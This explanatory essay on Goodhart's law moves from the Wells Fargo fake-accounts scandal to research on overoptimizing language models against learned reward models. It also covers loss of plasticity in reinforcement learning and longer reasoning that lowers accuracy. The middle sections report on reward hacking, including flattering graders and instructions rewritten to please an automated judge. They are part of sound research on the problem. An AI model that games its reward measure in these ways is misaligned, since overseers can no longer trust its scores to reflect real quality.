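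Lower targets and closer checking probably both helped. The newspaper articles came too late to have caused all of the improvement in 2013, but the new report card came before it, so the timing does not identify the lower targets as the cause.

### A record year for unused products

At the end of 2013, the cross-sell ratio stood at a record 6.16 products per household, 0.11 higher than a year earlier. The Justice Department found that 0.04 of the increase came from the bank starting to count accounts for sending money abroad, and 0.07 from a rise in products that had been inactive for at least a year. The ratio grew even though households were not using more products. The bank later estimated that as many as 10 percent of the products in the ratio, or about 0.6 per household, had not been used in the previous 12 months.

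Unauthorized accounts explain little of this. Wells Fargo's directors reported that removing every unfunded or potentially simulated deposit account, and every potentially unauthorized credit card, would have lowered the ratio by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 60 to 90 days, after which they no longer counted, but unused debit cards could stay in the ratio for up to four years. A false checking account therefore helped a banker when he opened it but added little to the ratio that investors saw.

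It is harder to establish that the targets reduced the total number of useful accounts. If the share of funded accounts falls from 90 percent to 77 percent, a bank that opens 17 percent more accounts still has as many funded ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, alleged in charges against former executives that the sales pressure produced more legitimate sales than the bank could otherwise have made. Stronger targets probably increased sales up to a point. But by late 2012 the executives were discussing a decline in daily sales, and all the growth in the ratio in 2013 came from unused products and a change in what the bank counted.

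The number of accounts also does not measure the damage. Customers paid millions of dollars in fees and interest that the bank had no right to collect, and some suffered lower credit ratings. After the scale of the misconduct became public in September 2016, Wells Fargo's shares lost about $7.8 billion in value. The bank later agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the criminal and civil investigations (Justice Department, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*). After a 38-day hearing, the OCC issued final decisions on the remaining former executives, in which it explained that thousands of employees had engaged in misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable targets.

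### Selling more and helping less

Strong sales incentives could have hurt Wells Fargo's customers even if every employee had been honest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Employers can often measure some of a worker's tasks much better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, stronger incentives for a measured task draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. In their example, teachers paid for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching pupils to write and speak well.

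A simplified version leaves out the risk that the original model also considers. Suppose a banker divides her effort between selling, *s*, and finding out what customers need, *h*. The bank pays her *b* for each unit of selling and nothing for helping, which she values at 1 per unit for its own sake. She chooses *s* and *h* to make this sum as large as possible:

b·s + h − (s² + h²)/2 − s·h/2

The last term makes each task more tiring when she is doing more of the other. For values of *b* between 0.5 and 2, her best choice is

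s = (4b − 2)/3 and h = (4 − 2b)/3.

Every increase in *b* raises selling and reduces helping. Suppose also that an account is useful only if the banker both sells it and checks that the customer needs it, so that the goal is *s* times *h*. The goal is 0.44 when *b* is 1 and peaks at 0.5 when *b* is 1.25. It then falls while sales keep rising, and reaches zero when *b* is 2 and she no longer helps anyone.

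The rewarded measure stops tracking the goal here, as Goodhart's law describes, but the banker has falsified nothing and may not realize that her customers are worse off. She has only put her effort into the work that is rewarded. Something like this probably happened at Wells Fargo alongside the fraud. During the January campaign, for example, some areas canceled training for the whole month.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus, even for tasks the employer can measure, when another essential task cannot be measured and workers will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. An employer who can measure the neglected task may pay for it instead.

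Gaming makes it much harder to reward the neglected task. Wells Fargo included customer surveys and the funding rate in its bonus plans, but some employees entered false phone numbers to avoid the surveys and moved customers' money to meet the funding requirement. An honest banker would have responded to the same measures by giving better service or opening accounts that people wanted. Concealment is also a practical way to tell gaming from neglect, since workers who have merely neglected a task have no reason to hide anything.

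### Where a false account starts to pay

In October 2012 Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for Wells Fargo's sales targets, sent the bank's chief risk officer a remark by the investor Charlie Munger: "Low goals do cause lower performance and high goals increase the percentage of cheating." A hypothetical example shows how both parts can be true.

Suppose a banker's honest effort *e* equals the incentive strength *b*. She does no gaming until *b* reaches 1, and above that she games by the amount g = b − 1. These choices would follow if she maximized

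b·(e + g) − e²/2 − g − g²/2,

where the third term is her risk of being caught. The first false account costs her 1 in expected trouble, so it is not worth opening while the reward is below 1. The bank rewards the measure, e + g, because it can't tell the two kinds of account apart. The goal is e − 2g, on the assumption that a false account does twice as much harm as an honest one does good.

| Incentive *b* | Honest effort *e* | Gaming *g* | Measure e + g | Goal e − 2g | Honest share of the measure |
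|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 63% |

The goal follows an inverted U that peaks at *b* = 1 and returns to zero at *b* = 2, where the measure reaches 3. Above the peak, the measure equals 2*b* − 1 and the goal equals 2 − *b*. The measure rises twice as fast once gaming starts, so a manager who watched only sales would think the stronger incentive was working better. Honest effort also keeps rising, so crowding out can't explain the goal's decline.

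The downturn depends on how harmful a false account is. If each one did half as much harm as an honest one did good, the goal would be e − g/2 and would keep rising when *b* exceeds 1, at half its earlier speed. The honest share of the measure would still fall exactly as before. The decline in Wells Fargo's funding rate is therefore not enough to tell whether the bank had passed the point where higher targets did more harm than good.

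The example also shows why the recovery is difficult to explain. At *b* = 2, the goal is zero. If the bank lowers the incentive to 1.5, the measure falls from 3 to 2, the goal rises to 0.5 and the honest share rises to 75 percent. If it instead keeps the incentive at 2 but checks more carefully, so that the first false account carries an expected penalty of 1.5 for the banker, gaming falls to 0.5, the measure falls to 2.5, the goal rises to 1 and the honest share rises to 80 percent. Lower targets and better checks each improve quality and reduce recorded sales, and Wells Fargo adopted both within about two years.

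Before that, the bank had kept its targets high and relied on catching offenders. By 2013 it was firing about 1 percent of its retail staff each year for sales misconduct. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, took this as good news, since it suggested to him that the other 99 percent were doing their jobs correctly. But the 1 percent included only the people the bank had caught, and it was firing another 1 percent each year, so the share who had cheated at some point was larger.

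## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward model

Many of the Wells Fargo employees who inflated their sales knew they were cheating. But a rewarded measure can improve while the results it stands for get worse, even when nobody involved is able to cheat. Researchers have measured this most precisely in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

Developers want a language model to give answers that people find helpful, but they can't ask a person to grade every answer during training. Instead, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model to predict the choices. This *reward model* gives any answer a single number, *r*. The usual training method assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

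1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88 percent. The score is the rewarded measure, and helpful answers are the goal. The counterpart of a stronger incentive is more optimization for a high score.

Developers can optimize a language model against a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's internal settings step by step so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In best-of-n, they leave the language model unchanged, draw *n* answers to each prompt, and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

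### A large model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured how much optimization a reward model can withstand. The experiment needed far more human judgments than the researchers could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people. Its score, which they called the *gold* reward, defined the goal.

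The researchers generated 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they rescaled so that the original model's answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

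They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the answers that the optimized system gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. If *u* is the fraction of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer, then best-of-n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. Averaging the natural logarithm gives

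KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that no two answers tie.

### Two laws and their peaks

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score *R* followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both laws, α determines the early gains and β how strongly further optimization lowers the score. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β exp(α/β − 1).

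Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score under best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, where it is one standard deviation above the starting average. Reaching that divergence takes about 147 draws.

| Answers drawn, *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
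| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stops roughly in the right place loses little. Anywhere from 30 to 1,000 draws gives at least 95 percent of the best result. Even 60,000 draws give much better answers than one draw, and it would take about 24 million to bring the gold score back to zero.

The same two constants in the law for reinforcement learning would put the peak at a KL divergence of about 400. This does not show that reinforcement learning is safer, because the researchers fitted the constants separately for each method. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in scores. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

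The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is weaker because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which cannot be right. Both laws are curves fitted to data, with no theory to predict when they should fail.

Larger proxies withstood more optimization, as did proxies trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

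These are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. The best of 100 answers was a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

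The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want. The curves show how far a proxy can diverge from the gold model whose labels it was trained on. With human judges, the total error could be larger.

A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4, a larger language model, judge whether each summary was better than a reference summary. The share of summaries that won rose and then fell as the models moved further from their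 starting point. Many of the runs that were only loosely constrained to stay near that point did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a best-of-n formula fitted them about equally well. Larger models were less prone to the decline, unlike in the OpenAI experiment. This is probably because in direct training the language model also serves as its own reward model, so a larger one predicts people's preferences more accurately.

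### Why the gold score turns down

An imperfect proxy does not by itself make the gold score fall. In the simplest regressional case of Goodhart's law, where the noise is independent and normally distributed, the gold score still rises, but by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds approximately when the noise is not normal but always very small. The gold score did fall in their experiments, so either the noise was of another kind or something other than noise contributed.

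They blame mostly the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. As optimization proceeds, the answers become less like those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They interpret the constants of their laws in these terms. Suppose the proxy score in the example above rose by 1.2 for each unit of *d*. At 147 draws it would be 2.4, and the gold score 1.0. Of the 1.4 gap, noise would account for 0.4, which is (1.2 − α) times *d*, and extremal failure for the other 1.0, which comes from β.

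They left out the adversarial variant because they considered their models too weak for it, and warned that their laws might break down for more capable models.

The extremal explanation is plausible, but the researchers only expect it to be true and did not test it. Independent noise can also bend the curve if it includes rare, large errors. Suppose gold scores follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy score equals the gold score, except that a glitch adds 10 points to the proxy score of one answer in a thousand, picked at random. The average gold score of the best-of-n answer is then as follows.

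| Answers drawn | Average gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |

With 150 draws there is usually no glitch, and the best answer is chosen. With 3,000 there is a 95 percent chance of at least one glitch, and a glitched answer beats every sound one although it is no better than average. With 10,000 there are about ten glitched answers, and the best of those is chosen, so the gold score recovers somewhat. The glitched answers need not be long, strange or unlike the training examples, so a drop in the gold score is not enough to identify extremal failure.

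### Selection without a motive

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the language model, in this example or any other. The model produces each answer separately, with no information about how many others there will be or how a program will choose among them, so it gives the same mix of answers whether the program keeps the first one or the best of 60,000.

That rules out all three causes that could explain a decline in people. Crowding out requires a willingness to work that pay can weaken, but the last answer comes from the same distribution as the first. Choking requires a skill that fails under pressure, but the best answer in the pool, by the gold model's score, keeps improving on average as the pool grows, and the program just doesn't pick it. Gaming requires someone who knowingly raises the measure in ways that don't serve the goal, but the model doesn't pursue the score, and the program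 that selects for it only compares numbers.

The measure rises while the goal falls, as in gaming, but the cause is that optimization favors answers the reward model overrates. Each answer's score is partly quality and partly error, and the more answers there are, the more likely it is that error contributes a lot to the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most.

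Even if earlier training had taught a model to flatter graders, that intent, if one can call it that, would be the same at every *n* and could not explain why the results get worse as *n* grows. Flattering answers would be in the pool from the start, and best-of-*n* would find them. Such training is possible for many models today but unlikely for those of Gao and colleagues, which had learned to answer prompts by imitating human demonstrations and had not yet received any reward for a high score.

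The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which does change the model and can make a one-in-a-million answer routine. But the change does not require any understanding of the proxy's weaknesses. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the process only has to keep favoring outputs with high scores. The two methods also have similar curves of gold against proxy scores, which suggests a common cause.

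Wahi extends the comparison to a third method, in which developers repeatedly revise a model's written instructions. In a case from his own work, one revision raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new instructions had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored favorably, and the system got neither better nor worse at its real task of identifying defects. This is a single case from a production system, not an experiment.

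### Effort, or something like it

The main rival description comes from economics. The multitask model, in which Wells Fargo's honest bankers neglect whatever the bank doesn't measure, does not need anyone to cheat either. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply it to AI systems. Their agent divides a fixed budget, such as computation, among several qualities of an answer, of which the evaluation covers only some. If *w* is the true value of a quality and *r* its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the quality were worth

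λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Here λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. They prove that the agent puts too little into the qualities the evaluation misses, and that the result is always worse than the best possible use of the budget.

Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that a language model does not make an effort. They require only that it behave *as if* it were solving this problem, which is how economists often defend their models of people. The description partly fits optimized answers. If human raters can't easily tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing falsehood, a reward model trained on their choices will overvalue pleasing answers, and the language model optimized against it will behave as if it put more effort into pleasing than into being right.

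But the model does not explain the initial rise in quality. When λ is zero, the agent already divides its budget perfectly, so the evaluation can only make things worse. Suppose two equally valuable qualities each equal the square root of the effort put into them, and the evaluation covers one of them at its true value. With a budget of 1, total quality is 1.41 when λ is 0, 1.34 when it is 0.5 and 1.09 when it is 0.9. The language models in the OpenAI experiment were far from perfect at the start, and optimization first made them better. Wang and Huang do conjecture that quality rises and then falls, but as the agent becomes more capable, not as the incentive grows.

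Best-of-n causes a second difficulty. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. A model under best-of-n behaves the same either way, so λ is zero and there should be no distortion. Treating the model and the selecting program together as the agent avoids this problem, but the program has no budget to divide, and "effort" then just means selection.

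The two accounts also call for different remedies. In the multitask model, the evaluation leaves something out, so the remedy is to measure it or make the agent care about it for its own sake. Gao's proxies learned from the gold model's overall preferences, so the designers had left nothing out, but the proxies learned those preferences imperfectly. The accounts overlap, since a small proxy may in effect ignore some qualities, and Gao and colleagues concede the resemblance. Measuring one more quality, however, would not fix a random glitch.

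The multitask model may better fit systems that use tools and have to ration their computation. Wang and Huang argue that the number of qualities worth checking grows faster than the number of tools, because each pair of tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. They predict that the same language model will do worse on unchecked qualities when it has more tools, but they have not tested this.

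### When more optimization does harm

In best-of-n, drawing more answers can lower the winner's expected gold score only if, over some range, a higher proxy score goes with a lower average gold score. Let q(u) be the average gold score of answers at rank *u*, when all the answers the model might give are ranked by proxy score from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The more answers are drawn, the higher the winner is likely to rank, so if q rises all the way, more draws always raise the winner's expected gold score, however poor the proxy is. As Wahi notes, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless because it ranks the answers correctly.

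Take an invented case in which q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 95th percentile and then plunges to zero at the very top. The average gold score of the best-of-n answer is

99n / ((n + 1)(n + 100)),

which is 0.49 for one draw, peaks at 0.82 for ten and is back to 0.49 for a hundred. Errors in the top 5 percent of answers are enough to undo all the benefit of selection.

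Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the gold score can change under best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", which is too strong, since their own list includes steady improvement.

They also claim to prove that the curve can change direction at most once for any gold reward that is bounded and never negative. The glitch example contradicts this, because its curve peaks near 150 draws, bottoms out near 3,000 and rises again. Cutting off the most extreme gold scores and adding a constant would make the example meet their conditions without changing the curve's shape. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if q itself changes direction at most once. This matters because their procedure for finding the best number of draws assumes a single peak.

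The experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences to provide the gold labels, and the proxies had 44 million parameters. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, as expected. In others the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and the best choice was not to optimize at all.

Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging, for example by choosing among the *n* answers at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In a simulation in which the proxy ranked only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers wrongly, well-tuned hedging gave a gold score about 10 percent higher than plain best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. Tuning the odds requires gold scores for a sample of answers, which is practical if a better judge exists but is too expensive to use every time.

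### What more data buys

A proxy can also avoid the decline by being cautious about its own errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold score, given all the comparison data. They show, as a step in a longer proof, that the average gold score of the chosen answers then equals their average proxy score:

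E[gold score of the choice] = E[proxy score of the choice].

This is because the choice depends only on the prompt and the data, and the proxy already includes all the information in the data about the gold score. More optimization raises the right-hand side or leaves it unchanged, so the gold score on the left may stop rising but can't fall.

In the glitch example, an ideal proxy would convert a raw score of 10 to 0, because a score that high almost certainly contains a glitch. Best-of-3,000 would then give an average gold score of about 3.5 instead of 0.9, with the same language model and no new information about any answer. The gold score therefore falls because the proxy gives high scores that the evidence does not support, not because it lacks information. Nobody can compute the ideal proxy for a real language model, and ordinary training does not produce it, so the gold score can still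 fall with actual reward models.

The main result of Aouad and colleagues concerns how much gold reward is available at all. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Either the data or the amount of optimization can limit the gold score. In the simplified setting, the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and an answer that appears in no comparison is no better than a random one on average. The best anyone can do is pick the best of those 2*M* answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal scores grows only as the square root of log *M*. The result also implies that the KL divergence should grow in proportion to log *M*.

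They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better than √log M when the researchers added random errors to the labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range of the data. For the two larger proxies, √log M was significantly better when the labels contained no errors.

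Either way, more data brings slow gains. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would raise √log M by only about 9 percent. The researchers tested best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed set of answers. They did not use human judges or train a language model against the proxies, so it remains open whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

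## Training that gets worse although the reward is correct

With a perfect proxy, best-of-n could never do harm by drawing more answers, but training changes the network that produces the results, and a long series of changes can ruin the network even when the reward is exactly right. The clearest evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, where the rewarded score is also the goal.

### A simulated ant that stopped walking

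Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a neural network to control an ant-like robot with eight joints in a physics simulator. The network earned reward for moving forward and one point for every time step, and lost reward for large actions and heavy contact forces. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps, or ended early if the ant jumped too high. The researchers judged the network by its total reward per episode. A network that exploited a flaw in the reward formula would have earned more reward, not less, even if the four parts don't add up to good walking.

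The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers also use to train language models on human preferences. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current network, then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It then repeats both steps with the updated network.

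The total reward, averaged over 30 runs, rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and it never walked efficiently again, although training continued to 50 million. The ant, the floor and the reward stayed the same throughout. Two other simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, also got much worse in runs of up to 100 million steps. Researchers typically stop these experiments at 3 million steps, about where the ant's performance peaked, so many of them would have missed the collapse.

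### How a network stops learning

The task was fixed, but the data changed as the ant learned to walk. It got into new positions, and the network had to keep learning from them. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adam on Local Time* that reinforcement learning borrowed many of its tools from settings where the data do not shift in this way.

One of those tools is Adam, the rule that decides how far to move each weight. For each weight it keeps a running average *m* of the recent gradients (the adjustments that the data call for) and a running average *v* of their squares, and it moves the weight by

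learning rate × m / √v.

With steady gradients the fraction is 1. But under the standard settings *m* reflects roughly the last ten updates and *v* the last thousand, so *v* responds slowly to a sudden change. If a weight's gradient becomes 100 times larger and stays there, the first update is 3.3 times the normal size, and after a dozen updates they are 6.6 times the normal size. If both averages cover the same span, the fraction cannot exceed 1. Dohare and colleagues found very large updates throughout training with the standard settings and much smaller ones after they matched the two spans.

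Meanwhile, the weights grow and units become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If an update makes that total negative for all the data the network receives, the unit always outputs zero, no gradient passes back through it, and ordinary training cannot reactivate it. Most of the units in the ant's network became dormant.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked this process in PPO runs on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. As training went on, the inputs to the network's last hidden layer grew, and the activity in that layer varied along fewer and fewer independent directions. In the collapsed networks, nearly every unit in the layer was dead. The network then gave about the same probability to every action, whatever was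 on the screen.

PPO has a safeguard meant to prevent this kind of collapse. It stops rewarding changes to an action's probability once that probability has moved by more than a set proportion since the batch was collected. But the safeguard applies to each situation separately, so it works only if an update for one situation hardly affects the others. This is not the case when the network represents different situations in nearly the same way.

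Moalla and colleagues show this with a toy network that has one live unit. Suppose the unit outputs 1 in situation *x* and 2 in situation *y*, and that two actions each start with a probability of 50 percent in both situations. PPO raises the probability of the first action in *x* to its limit, say 20 percent above its starting value, or 60 percent. The same change in the weights raises that action's probability in *y* to 69 percent, which is 38 percent above its starting value, although the limit there was also 20 percent.

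The damage also lasts. Moalla and colleagues saved copies of their networks at different points in training, then gave each copy the same amount of training to imitate a randomly generated network. Later copies did worse, and those from around the collapse did much worse. Dohare and colleagues call this declining ability to learn new things *loss of plasticity*, as distinct from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. They think both contributed to the ant's decline, since the network lost a good way of walking and could not learn another.

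Researchers isolated loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things, by training a network to classify pictures. It learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another two, through thousands of equally difficult pairs, always with correct labels. On the early pairs, it classified up to 88 percent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair it did little better than a linear model, the simplest kind of network, and with some settings it did worse. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because each test used only the pair the network had just learned.

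### Repairs, and a possible hidden proxy

The best evidence about the cause comes from the repairs, because growing weights and dead units might only be symptoms. Dohare and colleagues added a procedure called continual backpropagation, which finds the units that contribute least, gives them new random incoming weights, and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the rest of the network is undisturbed. At the rate they used for the robots, it replaces about one unit in each 256-unit layer every 40 updates. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, this kept the ant's reward rising through all 50 million steps.

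A penalty on large weights alone worked less well. It prevented the decline only when strong enough to hold the network at a mediocre way of walking, and even then the walker got somewhat worse. Matching Adam's two spans also helped, but not enough. Moalla and colleagues likewise found that changes to Adam improved the networks' internal measures without preventing the collapse. Their penalty on how far each update moves the inputs to the network's units worked better, ending the collapses in two Atari games.

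Oversized updates therefore seem to speed up the decline rather than fully explain it. The explanation is still incomplete. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse, even though it barely changed weight size, the number of dead units or the diversity of the units' activity. Moalla and colleagues also warn that they studied fairly small networks, none of them of the kind used in language models.

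One could argue that Goodhart's law still applies here because the training method itself contains a proxy. PPO raises an estimate calculated from a limited batch of experience, rather than the total reward itself, and it may fit that batch too closely. Moalla and colleagues' experiments support this view, since making PPO go over each batch more times brought on the collapse sooner. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, that PPO's performance sometimes levels off because these estimates become poor proxies for the true objective.

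That may well explain why learning stalls, but it fits the collapses less well. If PPO were exploiting its own estimate, it should have kept making substantial gains on that estimate while the score fell. In Moalla's runs, those gains shrank toward zero around the collapse, as expected of a network that could no longer learn. The question is still open. Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that PPO's performance still collapses and attribute this to a brittle coupling within the method.

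### Language models and exact checkers

Developers increasingly train language models on problems that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Exact checking seems to help. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), researchers trained models to write code over several attempts. When a learned reward model scored the code, the share of tests passed never clearly improved, and it collapsed after about 190 training steps. Two methods that ran the code and rewarded the result kept improving. The researchers argue that unfamiliar answers can mislead a reward model but not feedback from running code. They are right about the feedback, but training can still go wrong in other ways.

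*Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) describes such a failure in a model trained to solve Sudoku puzzles, with a verifier supplying the reward. Each group of attempts mixed the model's own with better ones from an outside source. This kind of training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

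Suppose the group contains four outside attempts, all correct, and four of the model's own, one of them correct. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The model's correct attempt gets +0.375 and each of its three wrong ones gets −0.625, so its own attempts average −0.375. Training on its own attempts then mostly teaches the model to avoid them, without showing it what to produce instead. In the experiment, the model's rewards stayed low and its answers got shorter.

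The researchers then averaged the rewards for the model's attempts separately. In the example, the correct attempt would now get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 each. After this change, the model's answers kept their length and its rewards gradually rose. The verifier was the same in both runs, so the failure came from how training used the rewards. The experiment does not show whether the negative scores or the shrinking answers did more harm, because they occurred together. The failure was also not an inverted U, since the model's rewards had never been high.

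In *ProofVerifier* (2026), a project that trained models to judge whether written proofs are correct, a working model occasionally collapsed during training. Its accuracy dropped abruptly, and the length of its output changed sharply at the same time. Just before a collapse became obvious, the model's reasoning often looked odd although its verdict could still be right, so the verdicts alone would have given little warning. The researchers use a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is fluent.

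A faulty reward produces a different pattern. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies training without an answer key, in which a model earns reward for agreeing with its own majority vote. Accuracy improves at first, then falls while the reward climbs to its maximum, which is Goodhart's law in its ordinary sense. Often the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

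Even with a faulty reward, collapse also depended on the network. In Ding's experiments with a small language model, it came from a direction of change shared by many problems, so a shift on one problem moved the answers to others. Removing that shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, although the reward was as faulty as before. Spillover from one situation to another also made PPO's safeguard fail in the Atari games.

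### Longer reasoning, worse answers

Accuracy can also fall without any training. Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually helps. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one set, the answer is always 2, because the model only has to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, mentioned alongside irrelevant mathematics or computer code.

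The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked the model to reason for more or less time. In the second, they let it choose, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The table shows how accuracy changed between short and long reasoning for three models of that year.

| Irrelevant material | Model | Told how long to reason | Left to choose |
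|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | near 100% to 85–90% | similar fall |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | no such fall | 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Mathematics | OpenAI o3 | stable | slight fall |
| Code | Claude Opus 4 | near 100% to about 80% | smaller fall |
| Code | DeepSeek R1 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Code | OpenAI o3 | rises | rises with one distraction, erratic with more |

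R1's fall to 30 percent is the most striking result but the weakest evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes. When a model chooses how long to reason, its longest answers may be the ones where it had already gone wrong. R1 did not show that fall when the researchers set the length. The declines in Opus 4 are more convincing because they also appeared when the researchers asked for longer reasoning.

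The models' written reasoning suggests why they made mistakes. They often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details, as if they had to use everything in the question. They also mistook questions for famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday but asked only how many rooms there were, and models tried to solve the birthday paradox. Adding irrelevant sentences raised o3's accuracy on such questions, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

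The decline did not occur on every task. The models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. On logic puzzles, when the researchers set the length of reasoning, Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered as the length increased. When predicting students' grades, models that reasoned longer tended to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the question largely corrected this.

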